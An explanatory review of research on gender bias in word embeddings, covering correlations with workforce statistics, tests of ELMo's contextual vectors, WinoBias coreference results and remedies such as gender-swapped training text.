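Suppose "nurse" has cosines of 0.34 and 0.38 with two female words and 0.16 and 0.20 with two male words. The difference between the means is 0.18 and the standard deviation of all four cosines is 0.092, so dividing the first by the second gives a score of 1.95. A job with a cosine of 0.21 with both female words and 0.20 with both male words would get the maximum score of 2, although the difference between its means is only 0.01. The score mostly reflects how consistently a job lies nearer to one gender's words, not how much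 nearer it lies.

The 2015 workforce figures came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Because the GloVe vectors covered only single words, Caliskan and colleagues shortened titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped those they could not shorten. For the remaining 50 occupations, the association score correlated with the percentage of women in the job at 0.90, so a straight line through the points would account for about 81% of the variation.

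Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison to most of the twentieth century. They averaged the vectors for a list of female words and for a list of male words, then measured how much closer each occupation's vector was to one average than to the other. In the Google News embedding, each occupation's share of women in 2015 accounted for 49.9% of the variation in these scores, a correlation of about 0.71. On the fitted line, jobs with equal numbers of women and men had almost no gender lean.

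Garg and colleagues also analysed nine embeddings, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990, and compared them with US census data. Scores and workforce shares were related in every decade, but less strongly than in Google News. Unlike in Google News, evenly split jobs lay nearer to the male words in every decade. A single regression line fitted to all the decades explained 23.6% of the variation. Letting the line shift from decade to decade raised this only to 29.8%, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women throughout the period. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average bias towards men shrank as women's share of these jobs grew.

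Sutton and colleagues ran the British version of the check, scoring 62 occupations from official statistics with GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text. The correlation between a job's gender score and its actual gender ratio was 0.57. "Secretary" was one of the most male words on their list, possibly because news reports use it for government ministers. GloVe gives the word a single vector that combines this use with the office job, while the employment figures cover only office staff.

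| Study | Text behind the vectors | Workforce figures | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues | Web pages | US, 2015 | 0.90 | 81% |
| Garg and colleagues | Google News | US, 2015 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Sutton and colleagues | Wikipedia and newswire | UK | 0.57 | 32% |
| Garg and colleagues | Historical American texts | US, 1910–1990 | 0.49 | 24% |

The choice of vectors probably explains only part of the gap between the first two rows, because Caliskan and colleagues found that the gender associations of their occupation words in GloVe and in the Google News vectors correlated at 0.88. The two studies also used different occupations and different formulas, and the formula can matter a great deal. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, report that their own measure closely followed employment trends, while some earlier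 measures had no correlation or a negative correlation with them.

Sutton and colleagues then used the difference between "himself" and "herself" to remove the gender direction from the vectors, and the correlation with employment fell to 0.178. The correlation was no longer statistically significant, but with only 62 occupations, its true value could still be as high as about 0.4.

### What such a correlation shows

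A high correlation means that jobs with more women tend to lie nearer to female words, but individual jobs can still be misplaced. If women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the workers in three jobs, scores of −0.06, 0 and 0.06 would correlate perfectly with these shares. So would scores of −0.16, −0.10 and −0.04, although all three jobs, including the one with 80% women, would then lean male. The position of evenly split jobs therefore matters as well as the correlation. In the historical embeddings, these jobs lean male, so the embeddings are not a neutral record of employment.

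Exaggeration can also go undetected. Scores of −0.60, 0 and 0.60 would correlate perfectly with the same shares, and a cosine doesn't show how large the lean should be for a job with 80% women. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared text with vectors and found that the lean of "nurse" grew several times over during training, which suggests that such exaggeration does occur.

A third factor could also explain a correlation between embedding scores and workforce figures. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) studied social media posts from different American cities in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*. They found that WEAT scores for Black names were strongly correlated with local measures of racial hostility, but only because of how frequently the names occurred. For occupations, the most obvious third factor is people's beliefs about who does a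 job. An embedding that reflected only those beliefs would still correlate clearly with employment.

### Is an accurate association a bias?

Rozado argues that calling an embedding biased for associating men with plumbing and women with nursing is misleading, because the US workforce is divided this way. He would use a separate term for models that capture real differences between groups. His strongest evidence is that the same method recovers facts unrelated to prejudice. In the Google News vectors, a scale from poor to rich ranks countries roughly by economic output, and a scale from cheap to expensive ranks car brands roughly by price. He also points out that male words are closer than female words to "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer" as well as to "programmer" and "engineer", so the associations are not uniformly favorable to men.

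Caliskan and colleagues give a similar example with first names that both women and men use, such as "Kelly" and "Jamie". The gender lean of a name's vector had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with that name in the 1990 census. Few people would call this a stereotype. In a first draft of the study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) concluded that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". A researcher who wants to work out from old job advertisements whether more men or more women did certain jobs needs the stereotyped associations. The historical work of Garg and colleagues would be impossible without them.

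The same draft acknowledges that these associations would be harmful in a program that assesses job applicants. If 5% of mechanics are women, a mechanic picked at random is unlikely to be a woman, but that does not mean a woman who applies for the job is less likely to be a good mechanic. That figure depends on who trained for the work, who applied and whom employers turned away. A program that used it to rank applicants would count past exclusion against current applicants and help keep the figure at 5%. Narayanan warns in the University of Bath's *Biased bots* that AI systems may perpetuate patterns that society is trying to leave behind. The 2016 draft adds that developers often stop a system from learning once it is in use, so an association from old text may outlast the employment pattern behind it.

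Accurate proportions can also produce distorted decisions when a program has to choose a single answer. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", so a translator into English has to pick one. If 60% of the people in a job are men and the program always picks the more likely pronoun, everyone in that job becomes "he". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried their 50 occupations in Google Translate, which returned "he" for most and "she" for about a quarter. The gender lean of the word vectors almost perfectly predicted the pronoun. Both systems had evidently picked up similar patterns from text, but the researchers had no access to the translator's internal workings, so they could not show that the vectors caused its choices.

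Part of the disagreement is about the word "bias". Caliskan and colleagues use it for any prior information. They call a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from aspects of culture that lead to harm, and an action "prejudiced" when it is based on a stereotyped bias. By these definitions, an accurate association can be a bias, but there is no prejudice until someone acts on it. In their 2016 draft they were therefore sceptical of debiasing the vectors, and in the published paper they recommend setting explicit rules for acceptable behaviour instead. This approach works only if whoever builds the final system knows about the associations and checks its decisions.

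Bommasani and Liang define bias as a distance from a stated reference, which could be equal association with both genders, the actual workforce or the training text. In a simple version of their method, if "nurse" has a cosine of 0.36 with female words and 0.18 with male words, its female share is two thirds. Measured against equality, this gives a bias of 0.33 towards women. Measured against a workforce with 90% women, it gives a bias of 0.47 towards men. The method makes the choice of reference explicit, but it relies on the strong assumption that a ratio of cosines is comparable with a proportion of workers. The accuracy of an association is a good reason to keep it in a description of the labour market, but it does not justify using it to judge an individual.

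### Separating workforce share from stereotype

Occupations where employment and popular belief disagree are the most informative about whether embeddings reflect one or the other. To find them, Garg and colleagues used crowd ratings collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Among occupations with both kinds of data, the ratings accounted for 65.5% of the variation in embedding scores, and the share of women accounted for 45.2%. The researchers then used the share of women to predict each job's embedding score and its crowd rating. The errors in the two predictions had a correlation of 0.811, so when a job lay nearer to female words than its share of women predicted, people usually also rated it more feminine than predicted.

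In the preprint of the study, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) also entered the crowd ratings and the share of women into a single regression. The ratings still predicted the embedding scores, but the share of women was no longer a significant predictor. This suggests that the Google News vectors follow stereotypes more closely than employment, although the employment data also fit the text less well than the ratings do. The employment data are for 2015 only, while the news articles cover several years, and an official job category may be broader or narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. Such mismatches weaken the apparent role of employment even if the embedding reflects it accurately. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) tests embeddings against surveys of beliefs.

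Jobs split evenly between men and women offer another test, because employment figures give no reason for the words for these jobs to lean either way. Their male lean in the historical texts could equally come from stereotyping or from a general tendency to write about men. *Based on billions of words on the internet* (Bailey et al., 2022) found that even words for people in general lie nearer to words for men in web text. A general tendency would shift all evenly split jobs by a similar amount, whereas job stereotypes would push some towards female words and others towards male ones. Comparing these jobs with one another would therefore distinguish the two explanations better than taking their average.

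Changes over time could also help test whether an embedding mainly reflects employment. If it does, a job's gender association should shift soon after a rapid change in the gender makeup of its workforce, and otherwise stay stable. The averages that Garg and colleagues report for each decade do move with women's employment, but this can happen even if the associations of individual jobs do not follow their own workforces.

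## Repeating the tests on ELMo in 2019

Direct bias and WEAT both need a single vector for each word. ELMo computes a new vector for "nurse" in every sentence, and as *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) points out, researchers had designed the existing tests for words, not for their single occurrences. Basta and colleagues, who presented their study at a workshop in Florence in August 2019, adapted five measurements from work on static embeddings. They asked whether contextual embeddings carry gender bias, how they compare with ordinary and debiased static embeddings, and whether different tests give the same result. Three of the tests indicated less bias than in word2vec. In the fourth, a classifier could predict gender from ELMo's vectors almost as well as from debiased word2vec vectors, and ELMo scored higher on the fifth than word2vec had before debiasing.

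### Getting vectors from sentences

Basta and colleagues chose ELMo over BERT, which was already available in 2019, because ELMo gives one vector for each whole word. With BERT, they would have had to combine the pieces of split job titles, which could have affected the results. Because they did not test BERT, none of the five results applies directly to it.

ELMo needs whole sentences as input, so the researchers took them from the English half of an English–German news corpus, which has 464,947 lines and about ten million words. They reused the definitional pairs and the list of professions from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and Gonen and Goldberg's lists of 1,000 and 5,000 strongly gendered words. They had to leave out words that never occurred in the corpus, but did not report how many there were. They also did not specify which of ELMo's layers the vectors came from.

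To find the gender direction, the program picked random sentences that contained a word from a definitional pair and replaced that word with its partner. From "She opened the meeting", for example, it would make "He opened the meeting". It then ran both sentences through ELMo and subtracted one vector from the other:

d = vector of "she" in the first sentence − vector of "he" in the second

The rest of the sentence is identical, so d reflects only the effect of swapping the two words, including any change in how ELMo encodes the context. Principal component analysis of many such differences gives the gender direction, g. For comparison, the researchers repeated the analysis with random words.

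To measure direct bias, they collected the sentences that contained an occupation and dropped those that also contained a definitional gender word. Without this rule, the pronoun in a sentence such as "He was my doctor" would affect the score for "doctor".

The other three tests need exactly one vector per word, because a word with several vectors could be sorted into both the female and the male group. The researchers therefore drew one random sentence for each word, ran the test, and repeated the procedure ten times with new sentences.

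### Five tests with different answers

The table compares ELMo with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The word2vec figures come from Bolukbasi and colleagues and from Gonen and Goldberg, and the brackets show the lowest and highest values from the ten ELMo runs.

| Test | word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation among definitional pairs | One dominant direction | Not compared | One main direction, but less dominant |
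| Direct bias | 0.08 | 0 by design | 0.03 |
| Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% | 70.1% (69.1–71.3%) |
| Classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 85.56% (83.33–88.43%) |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.89 (0.801–0.961) |

In ELMo, the first component was still much larger than the others, while random words showed no dominant direction. But the first component was less dominant than in word2vec, which Basta and colleagues take as a possible sign of less bias. This is weak evidence, because the test includes no occupations, only words such as "she" and "he", which ought to differ in gender. A less dominant first component also affects the next test. If ELMo spreads gender over several directions, an occupation can have a low cosine with the first one and still be strongly gendered in the others.

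The direct bias of 0.03 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees from the gender direction, compared with 85 degrees for word2vec. Basta and colleagues think the reduction probably comes from using different vectors for the same occupation in different sentences. However, the formula averages absolute values, so it cannot distinguish a consistent lean toward one gender from a lean that changes with the sentence. If "architect" has cosines of 0.05, −0.03, 0.02 and −0.02 in four sentences, its direct bias is 0.03, although its average cosine is only 0.005. Its direct bias would also be 0.03 if all four cosines were −0.03.

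The clustering test showed the clearest reduction in bias. The two clusters matched the gender labels for about 70% of the words, and the ten runs differed by little more than two percentage points. But the classifier still predicted the gender of unseen words with 85.56% accuracy. Clustering divides words by their largest differences, which in ELMo may include the sentence's topic or the word's grammatical role, while a classifier can use any differences that match gender. ELMo's vectors therefore still contain gender information, but gender no longer determines the main division between them.

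The classifier was less accurate in all ten runs than it was on hard-debiased word2vec, though in the most accurate run the gap was less than half a percentage point. Its average accuracy was almost 13 points lower than on ordinary word2vec.

In the neighbour test, by contrast, ELMo showed more bias than ordinary word2vec. For each profession, the program found the nearest other professions and counted how many were stereotypically female or male. The correlation between this count and the profession's own gender lean averaged 0.89 over ten runs, and even the lowest run, at 0.801, exceeded word2vec's 0.747. Based on the squared correlations, a profession's own lean accounted for 79% of the variation in its neighbours, compared with 56% for word2vec. Ordinary GloVe was closer to ELMo, and its correlation of 0.820 in Gonen and Goldberg's experiments is within the range of the ten ELMo runs.

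### Two copying errors

The preprint by Basta and colleagues reverses two static-embedding figures from its source, giving the classifier's accuracy as 88.88% for ordinary word2vec and 98.25% for the debiased version. Taken literally, this would mean that debiasing had made gender easier to predict and that ELMo was only about three points below ordinary word2vec. The workshop version has the two labels right, so it is the better one to quote for this comparison.

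Both versions contain the second error. They give the neighbour correlation for ordinary word2vec as 0.774, but Gonen and Goldberg report 0.747, so two digits seem to have been swapped. Correcting this slightly strengthens the finding, because ELMo's lead over word2vec grows from about 0.12 to 0.14.

The conclusion of the workshop version still contains a related inaccuracy. It describes the classifier's accuracy with ELMo as only slightly lower than with debiased and ordinary static vectors. That is fair for the three-point gap with the debiased vectors, but not for the 13-point gap with the ordinary ones.

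### How comparable the figures are

Basta and colleagues compared their ELMo results with published figures from other experiments on static embeddings, rather than running the static tests themselves. Each difference in the table could therefore come from the type of embedding or from some other difference between the experiments.

One such difference is the origin of the gender labels. Gonen and Goldberg took the labels from the original word2vec embedding, so its 99.9% in the clustering test measures agreement with labels derived from its own vectors. ELMo's clusters were compared with labels from another model, trained on other text. If a word leans female in word2vec and male in ELMo, the test counts this as an error, even though both models are biased. Such disagreements may explain part of the drop from 99.9% to 70.1%. A fairer test would also label the words by their position in ELMo,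 or take the labels from human ratings.

In the neighbour test, Gonen and Goldberg looked for each profession's neighbours in a vocabulary of 26,189 words, whereas Basta and colleagues looked only among other professions. "Nurse" could therefore have "hospital" or "patient" as a neighbour only in Gonen and Goldberg's test. The restricted search removes many neighbours that have little to do with gender, which could raise the correlation, so ELMo's 0.89 is not strictly comparable with word2vec's 0.747.

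The models also learned from different texts. The word2vec vectors were trained on Google News, and the standard version of ELMo was trained on the 1 Billion Word Benchmark. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) found 5.37 million sentences with a male pronoun in the benchmark and 1.62 million with a female one. Stereotypically male occupations appeared in 3.40% of the sentences with male pronouns and 2.12% of those with female pronouns. For stereotypically female occupations, the figures were 1.52% and 2.28%. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) similarly found male entities nearly three times as common as female ones. ELMo's training text clearly contained stereotypes, but without the same counts for Google News, we can't tell which text was more stereotyped. Training word2vec on the 1 Billion Word Benchmark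 and testing it on the same word lists would have removed this uncertainty.

Using a single sentence for each word can also lower a score without removing any gender information. Suppose a vector for "nurse" has length 1 and a component of 0.08 along the gender direction, which gives a cosine of 0.08. If the sentence adds a part of length 2 at right angles to both the original vector and the gender direction, the total length becomes √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24 and the cosine falls to 0.08 / 2.24 ≈ 0.036. The gender component is unchanged, and a classifier could still use it. Averaging a word's vectors over many sentences would cancel much of the sentence-specific part and make the score more comparable to a static embedding's. The ten repetitions show how much the choice of sentence matters, but they do not correct for this effect because each run uses one sentence per word. Chance levels, the scores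 that unrelated vectors would get, may also differ between the two models.

The exclusion rule also means that ELMo's direct bias comes only from sentences without a definitional gender word, whereas a static vector for "nurse" reflects the word's uses next to "she" as well. The rule is reasonable for a study of stereotypes, but it probably makes ELMo's score lower than it would be in ordinary use, where many sentences contain pronouns. The 0.03 does not measure how strongly "she" or "he" changes an occupation's vector, because the rule removes sentences containing those words.

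The definitional list is also short, so a sentence that follows the rule can still reveal gender through a word such as "congressman" or through a first name. The paper mentions the rule only for direct bias. If the random sentences for "nurse" and "receptionist" in the neighbour test both contained "she", the shared pronoun could have moved the two vectors closer and contributed to the high correlation.

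### The same tests on other texts

Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2020), in *Extensive study on the underlying gender bias in contextualized word embeddings*, extended the tests to several kinds of English text and to Spanish. Detailed results appear in Basta's doctoral thesis, *Gender bias in natural language processing* (2022). The extended version improved the exclusion rule by also dropping sentences with other gendered words, such as "I listened to the congressman". It used sentences from TEDx talks, news, the European Parliament and PubMed, a database of medical literature. With vectors from ELMo's last layer, the results were as follows:

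| Source of sentences | Direct bias | Clustering | Classifier | Neighbour correlation | Professions in the neighbour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEDx talks | 0.031 | 67.9% | 87.1% | 0.160 | 144 |
| News | 0.028 | 66.4% | 83% | 0.971 | 114 |
| European Parliament | 0.050 | 68.4% | 86% | 0.919 | 142 |
| PubMed | 0.021 | 79.4% | 85.2% | 1 | 68 |

Direct bias was more than twice as high with parliamentary sentences as with medical ones. The difference, 0.029, is more than half the difference of 0.05 between ELMo and word2vec in the 2019 study. A direct bias of 0.03 therefore depends on both ELMo and the sentences used to measure it. One reason may be that the thesis averages over sentences rather than occupations, so common words count more. In the parliamentary text, "citizen" occurs 2,408 times and "judge" 1,071 times. In the TEDx talks, "student" and "teacher" are the most frequent,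 occurring about 150 to 160 times each, while "mechanic" and "firefighter" are among the rarest.

The classifier was the most stable of the tests, with accuracies between 83% and 87.1%. Clustering was stable for three of the texts but not for PubMed, where the highest and lowest of the ten runs were 22 percentage points apart. Only 409 of the 1,000 words on the clustering list occurred in the medical text, many of them in very different contexts. The choice of layer generally made little difference, except in the neighbour test on TEDx talks, where joining all three layers raised the correlation from 0.160 to 0.501.

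These neighbour correlations are hard to interpret. The program looked for the 100 nearest professions, but PubMed contained only 68 of the 200 on the list. Each profession therefore had all the others as its neighbours, whatever its vector was, so the correlation of 1 provides no information about ELMo. With 114 professions in the news text, any two share at least 86 of their 100 neighbours, so the correlation of 0.971 depends on small differences between almost identical lists. The thesis also used only the 100 most female and 100 most male professions, and leaving out moderate cases tends to raise a correlation.

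It is unclear how far this affects the 0.89 from 2019, because Basta and colleagues state neither the number of neighbours nor the number of professions. They report p-values below 10⁻⁴⁰ for all ten runs. A p-value that low with a correlation of 0.801 requires at least about 175 professions, so the original test was probably less restricted than the later ones. Still, the 0.89 is the result that most clearly contradicts a reduction in bias, and its test design is the least certain.

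Basta reached a similar view and advises against the neighbour test when a text contains few professions. This reverses part of the researchers' 2019 advice, which was to emphasise the classifier and neighbour tests when evaluating new debiasing methods because these showed the most bias. In the thesis, Basta instead describes the gender direction and direct bias as the most reliable measures because they depend less on particular word lists, but admits that direct bias does not separate the texts very well.

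In Spanish, many job words have a female and a male form, so the tests needed further changes. Direct bias was 0.12 for the female forms and 0.06 for the male ones. But a female form such as "enfermera" (nurse) should carry female gender, unlike the English "nurse". Basta tried to separate grammatical gender from social gender by removing a direction learned from about 7,000 female and 7,000 male nouns. That direction classified nouns by gender with only 45% to 65% accuracy, not much better than guessing, so the Spanish scores probably still reflect a good deal of grammatical gender.

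### How the study has been cited

The abstract of the 2019 paper describes contextual embeddings as "less biased than standard ones even when the latter are debiased". In the conclusion, however, Basta and colleagues write that they cannot tell clearly whether contextual embeddings increase or reduce gender bias, though they see a tendency towards reduction. They list three respects in which ELMo reduces bias and two in which it preserves or amplifies it.

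The second half of the abstract's claim, that ELMo is less biased even than debiased word2vec, has particularly little support. ELMo's direct bias of 0.03 is lower than ordinary word2vec's but higher than the zero that hard debiasing produces. The neighbour correlation is also higher in ELMo than in debiased word2vec. ELMo does clearly better than the debiased vectors only on clustering, and slightly better on the classifier test.

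Later papers cite the study for different claims. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) cites it for the finding that contextual embeddings are less biased than traditional ones, but adds that gender bias still has strong effects in applications. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020) cites it together with another ELMo study as evidence that contextual embeddings encode bias "just like standard word embeddings". The paper's summary of the study mentions the gender direction, clustering and classification but not the neighbour test, which would have best supported that reading. Tan and Celis cite the study only for the existence of gender bias in ELMo. All five tests are at least consistent with that claim, which does not depend on the comparison with word2vec.

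Basta's emphasis also changed. In the thesis abstract, Basta concludes that contextual embeddings strongly encode gender bias in words for professions and in stereotypical nouns, but does not repeat that they are less biased than static embeddings.

*Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) cites the ELMo study as a precedent for using direct bias on contextual embeddings. The paper applies the measure to Clinical-BERT, a version of BERT trained on hospital notes, even though Basta and colleagues had avoided BERT because of how it splits words.

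## Following gender from the sentence into a decision

Basta and colleagues ran five tests on ELMo, but none involved a program that makes decisions. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, from the same year, traces gender from ELMo's training text into the vectors for job words, and from there into a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. In sentences where only the meaning could settle this, the program relied on job stereotypes slightly more than a similar one without ELMo, even though ELMo's direct bias was lower than word2vec's. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about whether bias scores for vectors predict such behaviour.

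### From the training text to the job word

In ELMo's training text, where male pronouns far outnumber female ones, the researchers counted how often each kind occurred together with job words:

| Pronouns | Total | With stereotypically male jobs | With stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 5,300,000 | 170,000 | 81,000 |
| Female | 1,600,000 | 33,000 | 36,000 |

Male pronouns make up 77% of all pronouns, 84% of those that occur with stereotypically male jobs and 69% of those with stereotypically female jobs. A stereotypically female job is therefore more likely than average to appear with "she" or "her", but its pronoun is still usually male.

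To see how the gender of a sentence affects the vector for the job word, the researchers took 400 sentences with a gendered word from OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated English text, and made a gender-swapped copy of each. Zhao (2020), in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in NLP*, illustrates the next step with a sentence about a driver who stops at a hospital because "she was paid to do so". The researchers compute ELMo's vector for "driver" in this sentence and in the version with "he", and subtract one from the other. Basta and colleagues had subtracted the vectors of the swapped words themselves, but "driver" is the same word in both sentences, so any difference between its vectors must come from the context.

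Principal component analysis of these differences found two main components, whereas static embeddings have one. When the researchers plotted job words from a few test sentences, the first component separated female from male contexts. The second separated jobs such as "lawyer" and "developer" from jobs such as "cashier" and "nurse", whatever the pronoun. The researchers interpret the first component as the gender of the sentence and the second as the gender associated with the job. The second interpretation is less secure because it rests on inspecting a plot of a few words. If ELMo only added the sentence's gender to a fixed vector for each job, the subtraction would cancel the fixed vector and no job stereotype would appear. So if the second interpretation is right, the same pronoun must change "nurse" and "lawyer" in different ways. A direct bias score that uses a single gender direction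 could miss part of this effect.

The researchers then trained a classifier to tell from the job word's vector whether the person in the sentence was a woman or a man. In "the engineer went back to her home", the correct answer for "engineer" is female. The classifier was right for 95.1% of the male contexts and 80.6% of the female ones. ELMo's vector for "engineer" should reflect that this engineer is a woman, so high accuracy is not a sign of bias here, as it was in Gonen and Goldberg's test, where the classifier had to guess a word's stereotyped gender. The possible bias is the 14.5-point gap, which the researchers take as evidence that ELMo passes on male information more accurately than female.

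That difference comes from a small test. The training set had 539 sentences and the test set had 62, each with a swapped copy, so 14.5 points correspond to about nine sentences. The classifier also predicted "male" about 57% of the time, although the two genders were equally common. A classifier that predicts "male" whenever the vector is unclear would produce the same pattern, even if ELMo represented both genders equally well.

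### The WinoBias test

Coreference resolution is the task of finding the words in a text that refer to the same person or thing. A program that extracts facts from an article needs it to know who "she" is. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced a test called WinoBias to check whether such programs rely on job stereotypes. It has 3,160 sentences, each with a pronoun and two of 40 occupations. A typical sentence is:

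"The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients."

Whether the pronoun is "he" or "she", it refers to the physician, because the person with too many clients is the one who needs a secretary. In US labour statistics for 2017, 38% of physicians were women, so the version with "he" is pro-stereotypical and the version with "she" is anti-stereotypical. A program that ignores gender should do equally well on both. A program's bias is the gap between its F1 scores on the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets. F1 combines the share of the program's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds.

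In half of the test sentences, as in this example, only the meaning shows whom the pronoun refers to. In the other half, syntax helps as well. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" must refer to the physician, because the sentence would use "himself" if it meant the secretary.

WinoBias treats a job as stereotypically female if more than half of its workers are women, so "editor", at 52%, is a female job and "salesperson", at 48%, is a male one. Neither pronoun is surprising for jobs this evenly split, and including such jobs probably makes the measured gap smaller than it would be for nurses and carpenters alone.

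Zhao and colleagues tested three programs, and all three did better on the stereotyped sentences, by an average of 21.1 points. The program with the largest gap, 39.2 points on the sentences without syntactic help, uses hand-written rules and no word embeddings, so stereotypes can also enter a decision by other routes. Older programs use a list of how often phrases occur in male and female contexts, and newer ones learn the task from text such as OntoNotes. More than 80% of the people OntoNotes refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and male mentions are more than twice as likely as female ones to include a job title.

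Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues built a similar test at the same time for *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). They too found bias in three programs, and the size and direction of the bias for each occupation correlated with employment statistics.

Both tests use sentences that researchers wrote to be difficult. When Zhao and colleagues instead swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes text, their neural program's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Ordinary text usually contains enough other clues, so a WinoBias gap does not measure how often a program makes gendered errors in practice, and a program with no gap may still be biased.

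### What changed with ELMo

The 2019 study ran WinoBias on a coreference program that uses ELMo as well as GloVe, and compared the results with those for a program that uses GloVe alone:

| Embeddings | Clues in the sentence | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Meaning only | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| GloVe and ELMo | Meaning only | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 |
| GloVe | Meaning and syntax | 88.7 | 75.2 | 13.5 |
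| GloVe and ELMo | Meaning and syntax | 93.0 | 85.9 | 7.1 |

In sentences where only the meaning helped, ELMo raised the score by 3.1 points on the stereotypical sentences and by almost nothing on the anti-stereotypical ones, so the gap grew by three points. Where syntax helped, ELMo improved the score more on the anti-stereotypical sentences, and the gap fell by almost half. ELMo evidently handled syntax well enough to reduce the program's reliance on stereotypes when the grammar determined the answer. Averaged over the two halves of the test, the gap is about 20 points with GloVe and 18 with ELMo, so the study does not show that ELMo makes coreference more biased in general.

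In the hardest setting, the ELMo program's disparity is 29.6 points, three points (about 11%) higher than the GloVe program's. The paper's introduction overstates this difference when it describes the ELMo program's disparity as "nearly 30% higher", because 29.6 points is the size of the disparity itself, not the difference between the two programs.

Even those three points may not be due to ELMo. The GloVe figures come from a 2017 coreference program and the ELMo figures from a 2018 version of it, so the program changed along with the embeddings. The researchers tested the gap in each of the four rows and found that it differed from zero, but they did not test whether 29.6 differs from 26.6. The safest reading is that adding ELMo did not remove the bias where the program had to rely on meaning.

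### Swapping the training text or averaging the vectors

The study compared two ways to reduce the gap. One of them, which Zhao and colleagues had developed for the GloVe program, is to train the program on gender-swapped text. It works in three steps:

1. A program replaces names with codes, because a swapped pronoun would clash with a name like "John".
2. It exchanges gendered words throughout OntoNotes, using rules derived from crowd workers' rewritings. "John went to his house" becomes "E1 went to her house".
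3. The coreference program learns from the original and the swapped text together, in which every job occurs equally often with each gender.

In the 2018 experiments, the researchers combined this with hard-debiased GloVe vectors, and they also reported the parts separately:

| Changes to the GloVe program | Gap, meaning only | Gap, meaning and syntax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names replaced | 21.3 | 16.1 |
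| Names replaced, vectors debiased | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Names replaced, swapped text added | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 |

With ELMo, the same remedy reduced the gap to 1.0 point where only the meaning helped and to 1.2 where syntax helped too. The result probably includes debiased GloVe vectors, since the 2019 paper's figures for the treated GloVe program match the last row of this table. The program's score fell from 79.1 to 65.9 on the stereotyped sentences and rose from 49.5 to 64.9 on the others. It could no longer use gender as a shortcut, which had given the right answer only in the stereotyped sentences. On ordinary text, its score fell by 1.7 points.

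The other remedy needs no retraining. The program makes a gender-swapped copy of each sentence it receives, runs ELMo on both, and uses the average of the two vectors for each word. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* reports results for two versions of this neutralised program, with debiasing of the GloVe vectors as part of the treatment. Where only the meaning helped, the two versions left gaps of 14.3 and 11.1 points, compared with 1.0 when using the swapped training text. Where syntax helped, the gaps were 1.6 and 1.1 points and no longer statistically significant.

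The researchers connect the remaining gap with Gonen and Goldberg's finding that bias is hard to remove from an embedding, but a simpler explanation is possible. Averaging the ELMo vectors for a "he" sentence and its "she" copy gives the same result whichever version the program reads, so perfectly averaged vectors contain no information about which pronoun was in the original. A gap between the two versions must then come from another input, such as the GloVe vectors for "he" and "she", which hard debiasing deliberately leaves gendered. The coreference program had learned from stereotyped text to connect those pronouns with certain jobs, and averaging the ELMo vectors does not remove that association.

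Gender-swapped text remains a standard remedy, and *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a new method. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, object that it is impractical for models like BERT, which take weeks to train, and that it can strip meaning from gendered words without a counterpart, such as "beard". The first objection applies to retraining the embedding itself, but the WinoBias experiments left ELMo unchanged and trained only the much smaller coreference program on the swapped text.

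### Whether vector scores predict task-level bias

Choosing between embeddings would take much less work if a score such as WEAT predicted how biased the finished program will be. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) noted that research on debiasing embeddings assumed this but that nobody had tested it. They tested it with two static embeddings, word2vec and fastText, on two tasks, coreference resolution and hate speech detection.

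For each combination, they trained an embedding, calculated its WEAT effect size, built a program on it, and measured the gap in the program's performance between groups. They then altered the embedding to make it more or less biased and took both measurements again. One method changed the training text by removing some stereotyped sentences, such as those that pair "she" with "housekeeper", or some sentences that contradict the stereotype. The other changed the finished vectors, for instance by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". If WEAT predicts task-level bias, the two measurements should rise and fall together.

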